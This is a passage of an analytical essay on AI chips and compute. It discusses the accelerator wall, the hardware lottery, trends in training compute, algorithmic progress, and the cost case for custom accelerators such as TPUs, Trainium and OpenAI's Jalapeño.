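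Tesla's position was more like Google's, because it could use the chips itself to train the networks that drive its cars. It presented its Dojo training chip in 2021 but also kept buying Nvidia GPUs. It disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, though its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that work on a successor would restart. Having its own use for a chip was evidently not enough. Google also had a decade of software and several generations of hardware on which to correct its mistakes.

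Nvidia expects sales of up to $428 billion this year, most of it from data centres. Martin names Google and Amazon as the other dominant suppliers, and both could be their own first customers. A start-up had to persuade other companies to leave CUDA before it had the sales to pay for its next chip.

### The accelerator wall

Two engineers at Princeton doubted that specialised chips could keep improving for long. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), argued that such chips owed most of their progress to better transistors. They used data on 2,613 CPUs and GPUs to estimate how fast a chip ought to be, given its manufacturing process, size and power. They could then work out how much the designers had added:

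specialisation return = total improvement ÷ improvement expected from better transistors

Over about three and a half years, the speed of Bitcoin mining chips per unit of area rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7. Video decoders and graphics chips gave similar results. There are only so many ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a chip, so once designers have found a good one, further gains depend on transistors and will stop when transistors stop improving.

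Neural networks were a partial exception. On reconfigurable chips, the return from better design had risen as much as sixfold in a few years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the return to level off. They did not measure TPUs, which their paper uses only to illustrate design techniques.

In the 2026 retrospective, Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs "have hurdled the Accelerator Wall", citing the 3,600-fold growth of a pod. This misses the argument, because adding chips and electricity doesn't show that designers are getting more out of each transistor. TPU v4 has 2.2 times as many transistors as TPU v3 and 2.2 times the peak speed. Dividing the gain in speed by the gain in transistors gives a specialisation return of 1, which means that better design added nothing to the peak speed.

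Google's energy measurements are better evidence. On its own programs, TPU v4 did 2.7 times as much work per watt as TPU v3. Google attributes only about 40% of the improvement to newer manufacturing and the rest to design changes, such as more on-chip memory and switching off idle circuits. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had also suggested ways around the wall in a summary for the blog Computer Architecture Today, including better packaging and designing whole systems together. Google's pods are a good example of the second. The wall may limit a single chip while leaving plenty of room to improve the system around it.

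*Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, challenges the premise that transistors matter so much for neural networks. Its model divides a program's running time according to what limits each part. For a typical language model, arithmetic limits 64% of the time, memory bandwidth 26% and various delays 10%. Moving the same chip design from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one would speed up the arithmetic 14.5 times and the delays about 2.6 times. It would leave the bandwidth unchanged, since that depends on the memory. The whole program then speeds up by:

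1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Three generations of manufacturing would traditionally have meant an eightfold gain. The article also describes a 12-nanometre chip that outperforms Nvidia's A100 and H100 in simulation. That result calls for more caution, because a simulated chip has no manufacturing faults or unfinished software. The calculation is sound as long as memory stays the same, and it suggests that designers can still gain a lot by improving the supply of data.

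### The hardware lottery

In her essay, Hooker worries instead about the ideas that specialised chips discourage. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at matrix multiplication to train networks with many layers. Partly for that reason, the field underrated neural networks for decades. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

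Hooker fears that TPUs and tensor cores could do this to the next idea. She cites a 2019 paper by two Google researchers who tried to run capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Capsule networks use operations that are hard to express as large matrix multiplications. They ran reasonably well on CPUs, but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. A researcher who has to wait weeks for a result that a conventional network gives in a day will probably work on conventional networks. A chip is only worth building if its market will last at least three years, so hardware companies mostly design chips for ideas that have already succeeded.

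The Transformer fits this account better than Google's version suggests. Its inventors wanted a network that could process a whole sentence in parallel, and they trained the first Transformers on eight Nvidia GPUs. The chips suited the Transformer partly because people who had such chips designed it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that today's hardware, if optimised for Transformers, could hold back text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

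There are some good replies to Hooker's argument. Hardware does adapt when an idea looks promising enough. Hooker expected new chips to support networks with many weights set to zero, and the first such chips had already appeared when she wrote. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop methods for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it. Diffusion models, which mostly generate images and video, now take up more of Google's TPU training than the convolutional networks that were popular when Hooker wrote. Chips built for matrix multiplication have run a wider range of ideas than she feared they would, though all of them still rely on matrix multiplication.

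The hardware lottery is hard to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. McCarthy's old argument against Moravec offers a partial test: a good idea should still work on a small problem, even on a slow computer. Researchers have been able to try capsule networks this way on CPUs, and they have not displaced conventional networks. But small tests can mislead, since neural networks looked unimpressive for decades at the sizes early hardware could handle, and their advantage became obvious only when better hardware let researchers make them much larger.

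## 2018 to 2026: what has driven the growth of training compute

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published a blog post called "AI and Compute". It estimated how quickly researchers were increasing training compute, the total number of operations in a training run. The rate they found was so high that several people soon argued it couldn't last. Growth did slow down, but training compute is still growing far faster than chips are improving.

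### Measuring the trend

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so others have to estimate it. One way is to count the operations for each training example and multiply by the number of examples. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation.

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes OpenAI's main finding, that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.5 months. OpenAI later corrected the doubling time to 3.4 months, which means 11.5-fold growth each year. If compute had doubled every 18 months, as in the usual version of Moore's law, it would have grown only 12-fold over the same period.

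Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, questioned how long experiments could keep growing at that pace. If chips deliver 1.32 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending on the largest run has to rise 8.7-fold a year to sustain it. At that rate, five years after a $10 million run, the largest run would cost about $500 billion. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, disputed the conclusion that powerful AI must be near. If the achievements of those years had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute, researchers were getting less progress from each operation than it seemed, and progress might slow when budgets stopped growing so fast.

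For a while the sceptics seemed to be right. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that topped OpenAI's list. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a report also called *AI and Compute*, concluded that the growth was unsustainable and might already be slowing.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) explained much of the disagreement in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using data on 123 systems where OpenAI had used 15. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. Afterwards it doubled about every six months. Around 2015, a few large companies began training models 10 to 100 times as large as everyone else's, and compute for these doubled about every ten months. A single trend line fitted to both groups is too steep if the data end soon after the large models appear,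 and looks flat if the data start there. The ten-month figure rests on only 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition which models to include.

In such small samples, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on the choice of end point. In Epoch AI's list of hundreds of notable models, the record for training compute doubled every 3.5 months from the 2012 ImageNet network to Google's translation system of September 2016, almost exactly OpenAI's rate. That record stood until May 2018, when an image model exceeded it by a third. Measuring to that model instead gives a doubling time of 4.7 months.

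Estimates of growth also depend on what counts as training. Most of AlphaGo Zero's computation went into games it played against itself to generate data. OpenAI's figures imply a total of about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI's list now gives 6.5 × 10^20, probably because it leaves those games out. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the training compute of the ten largest models at any time grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018 without the AlphaGo programs, and 3.3 with them.

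The newest figure, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is growth of 5 times a year for the largest language models since 2020.

| Estimate | Models counted | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2018) | Largest runs | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Most models | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Large-scale models | 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
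| Epoch AI (2024) | Ten largest | 2018 to 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Largest language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 times a year around the newest figure. The largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, or growth of 4.2 times a year. The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on compute at 4 times a year and OpenAI's at 3 times, which suggests that training compute has kept growing, but that money also pays for serving customers.

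### Cheaper chips, more money and longer runs

Chips have improved much more slowly than training compute has grown. Since the early 2010s, their performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, which means it has grown by a factor of 1.32 a year. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range, everything else has to contribute a factor of 3.4 a year (4.5 ÷ 1.32).

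Performance per dollar has risen faster recently. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. This measure weights each chip by total spending on it. It also multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. The average rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation.

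The cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's trends page. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives an implied improvement in chips of 1.43 times a year, which falls between the two direct estimates. Part of the rising cost comes from longer runs, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for spending on more hardware at once.

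| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More computation per dollar | 1.43 | 22% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More money spent on hardware at once | 2.5 | 57% |
| Together | 5 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. They are approximate, since the estimates come from somewhat different sets of models.

Epoch AI also divided the growth since 2018 into physical quantities. The number of chips was again the largest source, growing by a factor of 1.69 a year, while training time grew by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Better utilisation may have added another factor of 1.1, though only 22 models had usable data. Clusters have grown so much that, by Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Colossus could repeat GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours.

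Most of the growth came from buying more hardware and running it for longer. This fits the mildest claim about AGI and hardware, that AGI needs more chips of the present kind. Better chips also mattered, because without a decade of improvement the same budgets would have bought much less compute, and companies might not have been willing to spend so much.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early, with more time but older chips and methods, or wait for better ones. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and the company uses whatever is available on the day it starts. The useful computation from a run of length T that ends on the chosen date is then proportional to:

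T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when the run length T equals 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and methods by a factor of 3, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is therefore 1/1.4 of a year, or about 8.6 months. If present trends continue, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless companies bought even more chips.

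### What a cheaper chip is worth in time

The same trends show how large an advantage a custom chip can give. If a chip halves a company's cost of computing, the company can train with twice as much compute as a rival that has the same budget but pays full price. Without the custom chip, the company would have to wait 2.5 years for ordinary chips to improve that much, or 1.7 years at the recent rate.

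But the rival doesn't have to wait for better chips. It can also raise more money, buy more hardware and train for longer, as the whole industry has been doing. The time it needs to reach the first company's present level is:

head start in years = ln(cost advantage) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute)

If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, a twofold advantage equals ln 2 ÷ ln 4.5 = 0.693 ÷ 1.504 = 0.46 years of growth, or about five and a half months.

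| Growth in training compute per year | Part not due to cheaper chips | Head start from halving the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.32× | 1.0× | 30 months |
| 2.5× | 1.9× | 9.1 months |
| 4× | 3.0× | 6.0 months |
| 4.5× | 3.4× | 5.5 months |
| 5× | 3.8× | 5.2 months |
| 6× | 4.5× | 4.6 months |

The advantage of a custom chip that halves the cost of computing hardly changes within the range of growth rates that Epoch AI considers plausible, but it increases a lot if growth slows. The leading laboratories have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend more directly on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and at that rate halving the cost would give a laboratory a lead of nine months. If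 budgets stopped growing altogether, the lead would be the full two and a half years.

The head start lasts only as long as the cost advantage. If both companies keep expanding at the same rate and the chip keeps its twofold cost advantage, the rival stays five and a half months behind. But the gap closes if Nvidia cuts its prices or releases a better GPU.

A twofold advantage from custom chips is realistic, at least on paper. In Epoch AI's price data for the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as the older H100, Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times as much, and Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much. Trainium2 therefore offered 1.9 times as much per dollar as the GB300, and TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much. When compute grows 4.5 times a year, those advantages equal about five months and seven and a half months of growth, respectively.

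These figures favor the custom chips, as Epoch AI points out, because Nvidia's prices include its profit, while Google's and Amazon's chips are counted at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. That is mostly the right comparison for Google when it chooses between its own chips and Nvidia's, although it leaves out what Google spends on design. Customers who rent TPUs also pay Google's margin, so the comparison doesn't hold for them. The figures also use peak speeds, which real programs don't reach.

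Chips are also only part of the cost of computing. If accelerators make up half the total, and the data centre, networking and electricity make up the rest, halving the price of the accelerators cuts the total by a quarter. The owner then gets 1.33 times as much compute for the same money, which is equal to 2.3 months of growth in training compute.

The advantage looks much larger in dollars. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Halving that bill would save about $20 billion a year, while halving the cost of GPT-3's training run in 2020 would have saved about $6 million. The head start in months may be no longer than in 2020, but the savings alone now justify designing a chip.

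### Algorithmic progress

Better methods can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This reduction over time is called algorithmic progress. The term covers better network designs and training methods, and usually better data.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 it took 44 times less training compute to match the accuracy of the 2012 ImageNet network. The compute needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency improved by a factor of 1.7 a year. Image recognition suits this method of holding the task fixed because researchers kept training networks on the same images for years.

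*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI uses a rounded factor of 3, with a range of 2 to 6.

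If training compute grows 5 times a year and better algorithms make each operation 3 times as useful each year, the combined growth is 15 times a year. At that rate, a chip that halves the cost of computing provides a gain equal to only 3.1 months of growth. Measured by logarithms, compute accounts for 59% of the combined growth and algorithms for the rest. Epoch AI estimated compute's share at about two-thirds for language models over the previous decade.

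These calculations treat algorithmic progress as a single number that applies to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a factor of 10. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left more than 99% of the supposed gain unexplained.

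They found much of it by changing the size of the models. The Transformer's advantage over the older recurrent networks grows with the amount of compute. Suppose two methods perform equally well at 10^15 FLOP, but every tenfold increase in compute improves the new method as much as an 18-fold increase improves the old one. At 10^23 FLOP, the new method performs as well as the old one would at 10^25, so a large laboratory gains a hundredfold, while someone whose computer can only manage 10^15 FLOP gains nothing.

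With such effects included, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers. That figure is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on extrapolating from small experiments to the largest models. The basic finding is more secure, and it makes compute more valuable than the usual division between hardware and algorithms implies, because some of the gains credited to algorithms are available only to organisations with enough chips.

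It also complicates McCarthy's idea of testing methods on a slow computer. A researcher who compared the two methods in the example at 10^15 FLOP would see no difference. A slow computer could eventually run the larger test of 10^23 FLOP, but at 10^12 operations per second it would take more than three thousand years.

### Why falling prices don't measure software alone

AI prices have fallen much more than threefold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. It fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

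Better software explains only part of the 13-fold annual fall in price, because cheaper chips and competition also contribute. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until rivals catch up. One of their readers added that investors have paid for some of the decline by covering AI companies' losses.

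Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes by combining benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the models that offered the best value. They then looked only at models with downloadable weights, which any company can run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about 3-fold a year to algorithms.

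If chips account for another factor of 1.3, algorithms and hardware together explain a 3.9-fold fall each year. The remaining factor of 1.3 to 2.6 may reflect shrinking profit margins.

How researchers define the price can matter even more than these causes. Epoch AI had earlier measured the price per token at a given performance and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Newer "reasoning" models, however, write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If a token costs a tenth as much but an answer takes ten times as many tokens, the user saves nothing. Gundlach and Lynch's team therefore measured the cost of the whole benchmark. They also found that the cost of running the best models of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as the models became larger and did more reasoning.

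Using more training compute can lower the price of a model's answers. A developer can train a small model on far more text than is efficient for its size, so that it performs as well as a larger one. Each answer then takes fewer operations, but training takes more. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which somebody first had to train. Both methods lower the price of answers, but they may not reduce the total compute behind the model.

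The 13-fold figure is useful for forecasting what a buyer will pay next year for today's performance, but it is a poor guide to how much less compute a laboratory will need to train its next model.

### Whether better algorithms require more compute

Algorithmic progress may depend on the supply of chips, although it has so far appeared here as a separate factor. Researchers have to test their ideas on the same chips used for training. If those tests limit progress, a chip shortage slows algorithmic improvements as well as training.

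AI companies spend as if experiments matter. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that most of the roughly $5 billion of computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54 to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had figures. These companies must think that another dollar spent on chips is worth about as much as another dollar spent on researchers, though some of the chips serve customers.

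Evidence also suggests that many useful ideas took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI's GPT-2 took to train in 2019, or more than eight H100 GPUs. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s could do GPT-2's training computation in about a week.

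This makes it unlikely that a limit on compute would stop algorithmic progress, but it is weaker evidence that progress would continue at the same speed. A list of successful innovations leaves out the failed experiments researchers needed to find them. Barnett also found that the compute used for innovations requiring substantial resources doubled every year. If the largest gains appear only at scale, as with the Transformer, the half of the list that needed little compute may have contributed much less than half of the progress.

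Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Between zero and one, extra researchers help, but without more compute their contribution has a ceiling. At one or above, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute.

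Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute as the total available for research, the elasticity was about 2.6, so researchers could replace chips fairly easily. When they instead counted how many experiments the compute would allow at the size of the best current models, it was about zero, so researchers could hardly replace chips at all. Both estimates use the same few companies, but the second assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

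A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Let C be the amount of compute for research and L the amount of research labour, each relative to today. If compute has a weight of 0.6, roughly its share of the companies' spending, a standard formula for the pace of research is:

pace = (0.6 × C^ρ + 0.4 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour | Pace with twice the compute |
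| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 0.71 | 2.0× | 3.6× | 1.5× |
| 0.83 | 2.2× | 13× | 1.5× |
| 1 | 2.5× | no limit | 1.5× |
| 2.6 | 3.7× | no limit | 1.6× |

AI systems can now do some of the research, so unlimited labour is no longer a purely theoretical case. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that compute would not hold back automated research until late in the process. He expected an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. Studies of other industries often give lower values, but he doubted that those values apply to a huge increase in highly capable labour. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and run them more efficiently. His critics can reply that even the best-designed experiment takes time on a chip, and that nobody has observed research with a thousand times more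 labour and the same hardware.

AI systems that do research also need chips, so a laboratory has to divide its hardware between running them and running the experiments they propose. The computing power needed for the first use is falling faster. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. If this continues, AI labour will become abundant sooner than experiments will, and the elasticity will matter more.

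The value of a custom chip depends surprisingly little on who is right about the elasticity. Unless it is close to zero, doubling research compute speeds up research by about half. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, and progress rose in proportion to research effort, they would improve about fivefold a year instead. That is optimistic, because the easiest discoveries usually come first. But a company that kept its discoveries secret could extend its lead every year, whereas the five-and-a-half-month estimate assumes both companies have the same algorithms.

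## 2023 to 2026: custom chips as a way to cut costs and secure supply

A company that designs its own accelerator can gain in four ways. It stops paying another chip company's profit margin, it can fit the chip to the models it runs, it gets a source of supply besides Nvidia, and it can use that alternative to bargain with Nvidia. These gains can occur separately. For example, a company can gain bargaining power from a chip it has never turned on.

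Until about 2023, only Google had custom AI chips that mattered much. Amazon was already making Trainium chips, and in 2023 Microsoft announced Maia and Meta announced MTIA. OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño chip in June 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that Anthropic had confirmed it was looking to build a chip too.

### Nvidia's margin

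In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, so customers paid about $100 for every $25 Nvidia spent on production. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports sales of $60.1 billion to the largest cloud companies. If Nvidia earned its average margin on those sales, it made about $45 billion of gross profit from them in three months, which explains why so many of its customers want to design chips.

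Companies that design their own chips can't save all of Nvidia's margin. Google's partner Broadcom, for example, charges a margin for turning Google's designs into chips that a factory can make. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) reports that Google has extended this partnership to 2031. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) describes Broadcom's margin as high but much lower than Nvidia's, which Nvidia also charges on the processors, switches and cables around the GPU.

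### The cost of a useful operation

Comparing chip prices isn't enough, because a cheap chip may be slow or hard to keep busy. A better measure is:

cost per useful FLOP = lifetime cost ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × hours of use × 3,600)

Lifetime cost means total cost of ownership, which includes housing, powering and operating the chip. The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. For a rented chip, the hourly rent can replace the lifetime cost, with the hours set to one.

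Patel, Xie and Nishball work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. They estimate that Anthropic pays Google $1.60 an hour for each Ironwood, about 41% less than the cost of a GB300, a recent Nvidia GPU. That puts the GB300 at $2.71. They expect Anthropic to reach 40% utilisation in training on Ironwood, compared with 30% on the GB300. Ironwood's 16-bit peak is 2,307 trillion FLOP/s and the GB300's is about 2,500 trillion. In an hour, an Ironwood therefore does:

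2,307 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 useful FLOP

Dividing by $1.60 gives 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The table applies the same calculation to the GB300, to an Ironwood at lower utilisation, and to an Ironwood that Google uses itself. Google's hourly cost is based on Patel and colleagues' estimate that the company pays 44% less than the cost of a GB200, the GB300's predecessor. The last column shows the cost of a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's.

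| Chip and user | Cost per hour | Utilisation | Useful FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 | $2.71 | 30% | 1.0 × 10^18 | $500 million |
| Ironwood, rented by Anthropic | $1.60 | 30% | 1.6 × 10^18 | $320 million |
| Ironwood, rented by Anthropic | $1.60 | 40% | 2.1 × 10^18 | $240 million |
| Ironwood, used by Google | $1.28 | 40% | 2.6 × 10^18 | $190 million |

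If Anthropic reaches 40% utilisation on Google's Ironwood TPUs, its cost per useful FLOP is 52% lower than on Nvidia's GB300 at 30%. At equal utilisation, the saving would be 36%, so the rest depends on a guess about how well Anthropic's engineers can program TPUs. Patel and colleagues give some reasons for the guess. Nvidia calculates its peak from a clock speed that the chip can't sustain without drawing too much power. Even in tests designed to favour them, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached only between 70% and 80% of their advertised peak. Anthropic also employs compiler experts who used to work at Google. If its utilisation fell to 19%, though, an Ironwood would cost as much per useful FLOP as the GB300.

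Many customers don't have engineers like Anthropic's. Patel and colleagues mention a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which TPU v6e, an older chip, gave one fifth as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs. They object that the test used public software that was only a couple of months old, and a list price of $2.70 an hour that no large customer pays. These objections are fair when judging what the chip can do. But a small company might well have had to use that software and pay close to that price, and then the benchmark would have been a better guide for it than Anthropic's contract.

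A newer SemiAnalysis report, *AWS Challenger*, uses measured output instead of an assumed utilisation. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real sessions of coding agents, AI systems that write software over many steps, on Amazon's Trainium3 and measured output per dollar of total cost of ownership at a range of response speeds. Trainium3 beat the GB300 throughout that range, along with every other accelerator they had tested except Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. Trainium3 could still improve on how long users wait for the first word of an answer.

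This is good evidence that a custom chip can beat a GPU on cost at work that companies pay for, but it covers only inference, and Amazon's engineers helped check the measurements of the chip's components. The exception for Vera Rubin also matters. By November Nvidia was already shipping it to several cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, so Amazon had overtaken a generation that Nvidia was replacing.

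### How many chips pay for a design

Rent and purchase prices leave out what the owner spent on designing the chip. That cost is roughly fixed, so the number of chips needed to recover it is:

break-even number = fixed design cost ÷ saving per chip

Suppose a chip costs $500 million to design and each unit saves $10,000. The company breaks even at 50,000 chips. Both numbers are invented, but the saving can be estimated from real prices. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 and about $53,000 for a GB200.

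The GB200's peak 8-bit speed is also about twice the Trainium3's, so the result depends on how many Trainium3s it takes to replace one GB200.

| Assumption | Saving per custom chip | Chips needed to recover $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illustrative saving | $10,000 | 50,000 |
| One Trainium3 replaces one GB200 | $28,000 to $33,000 | 15,000 to 18,000 |
| Two Trainium3s replace one GB200 | $1,500 to $6,500 | 77,000 to 333,000 |

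Amazon exceeds all of these thresholds. Its largest campus was designed for just under a million of the older Trainium2 chips, according to SemiAnalysis. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. At that rate it installs 333,000 in under eight weeks, although the count presumably includes Nvidia's GPUs. A company that needs only 20,000 accelerators should probably buy them rather than design its own.

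The calculation also assumes that the chip works and arrives on time. If the company sees a 50% chance of having to buy GPUs anyway, the figure doubles from 50,000 chips to 100,000. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes have yet to succeed, even though both started well before OpenAI's. Like Tesla, both companies had plenty of money and their own workloads to run. Microsoft mostly rents out Nvidia's hardware instead, which Patel and colleagues consider a mediocre business because any cloud company can do the same.

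### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI developed its own chip to get more computing capacity, cut costs and depend less on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom helped turn it into a product. The chip is for inference, so OpenAI still needs other companies' chips to train its models.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, though its announcement advertises this period as "from design to production". Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI expected to install a limited number of systems in 2026, with most of the planned output due in late 2027, more than three years after the first hires. Sixteen months is still very fast for a team's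 first chip, and OpenAI credits its own models with part of the speed. It also reports that AI assistance reduced the area of the chip's matrix circuits by 10%.

OpenAI invited SemiAnalysis to its laboratory to see the chip tested. On DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, Jalapeño generated more than 700 tokens per second for a single user. It produced more tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin had in results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, and about as many per dollar. Rubin's results, unlike Jalapeño's, relied on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Shan and colleagues say the technique usually reduces the cost per token three- to fivefold, so OpenAI should be able to improve on these results. Nvidia probably can too, since its Rubin software was also new.

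Shan and colleagues caution that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, although they watched some of the runs themselves. They also note that the models were not the largest or newest open ones, and that each test used a single prompt of fixed length. Coding agents go back and forth many times and build up long histories, which puts more strain on a chip's memory and the software that manages it. SemiAnalysis had no results for Jalapeño on that kind of work.

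Shan and colleagues consider the chip a general inference chip and reject the common press description of it as specialised for OpenAI's models. They saw it run models from three developers, as well as the 1993 video game Doom. The chip is suited to generating text. Like a TPU, it multiplies matrices in a systolic array, but it wastes less time on matrices too small to fill the array. Each group of cores has quick access to its own part of the memory, which shortens the wait for weights.

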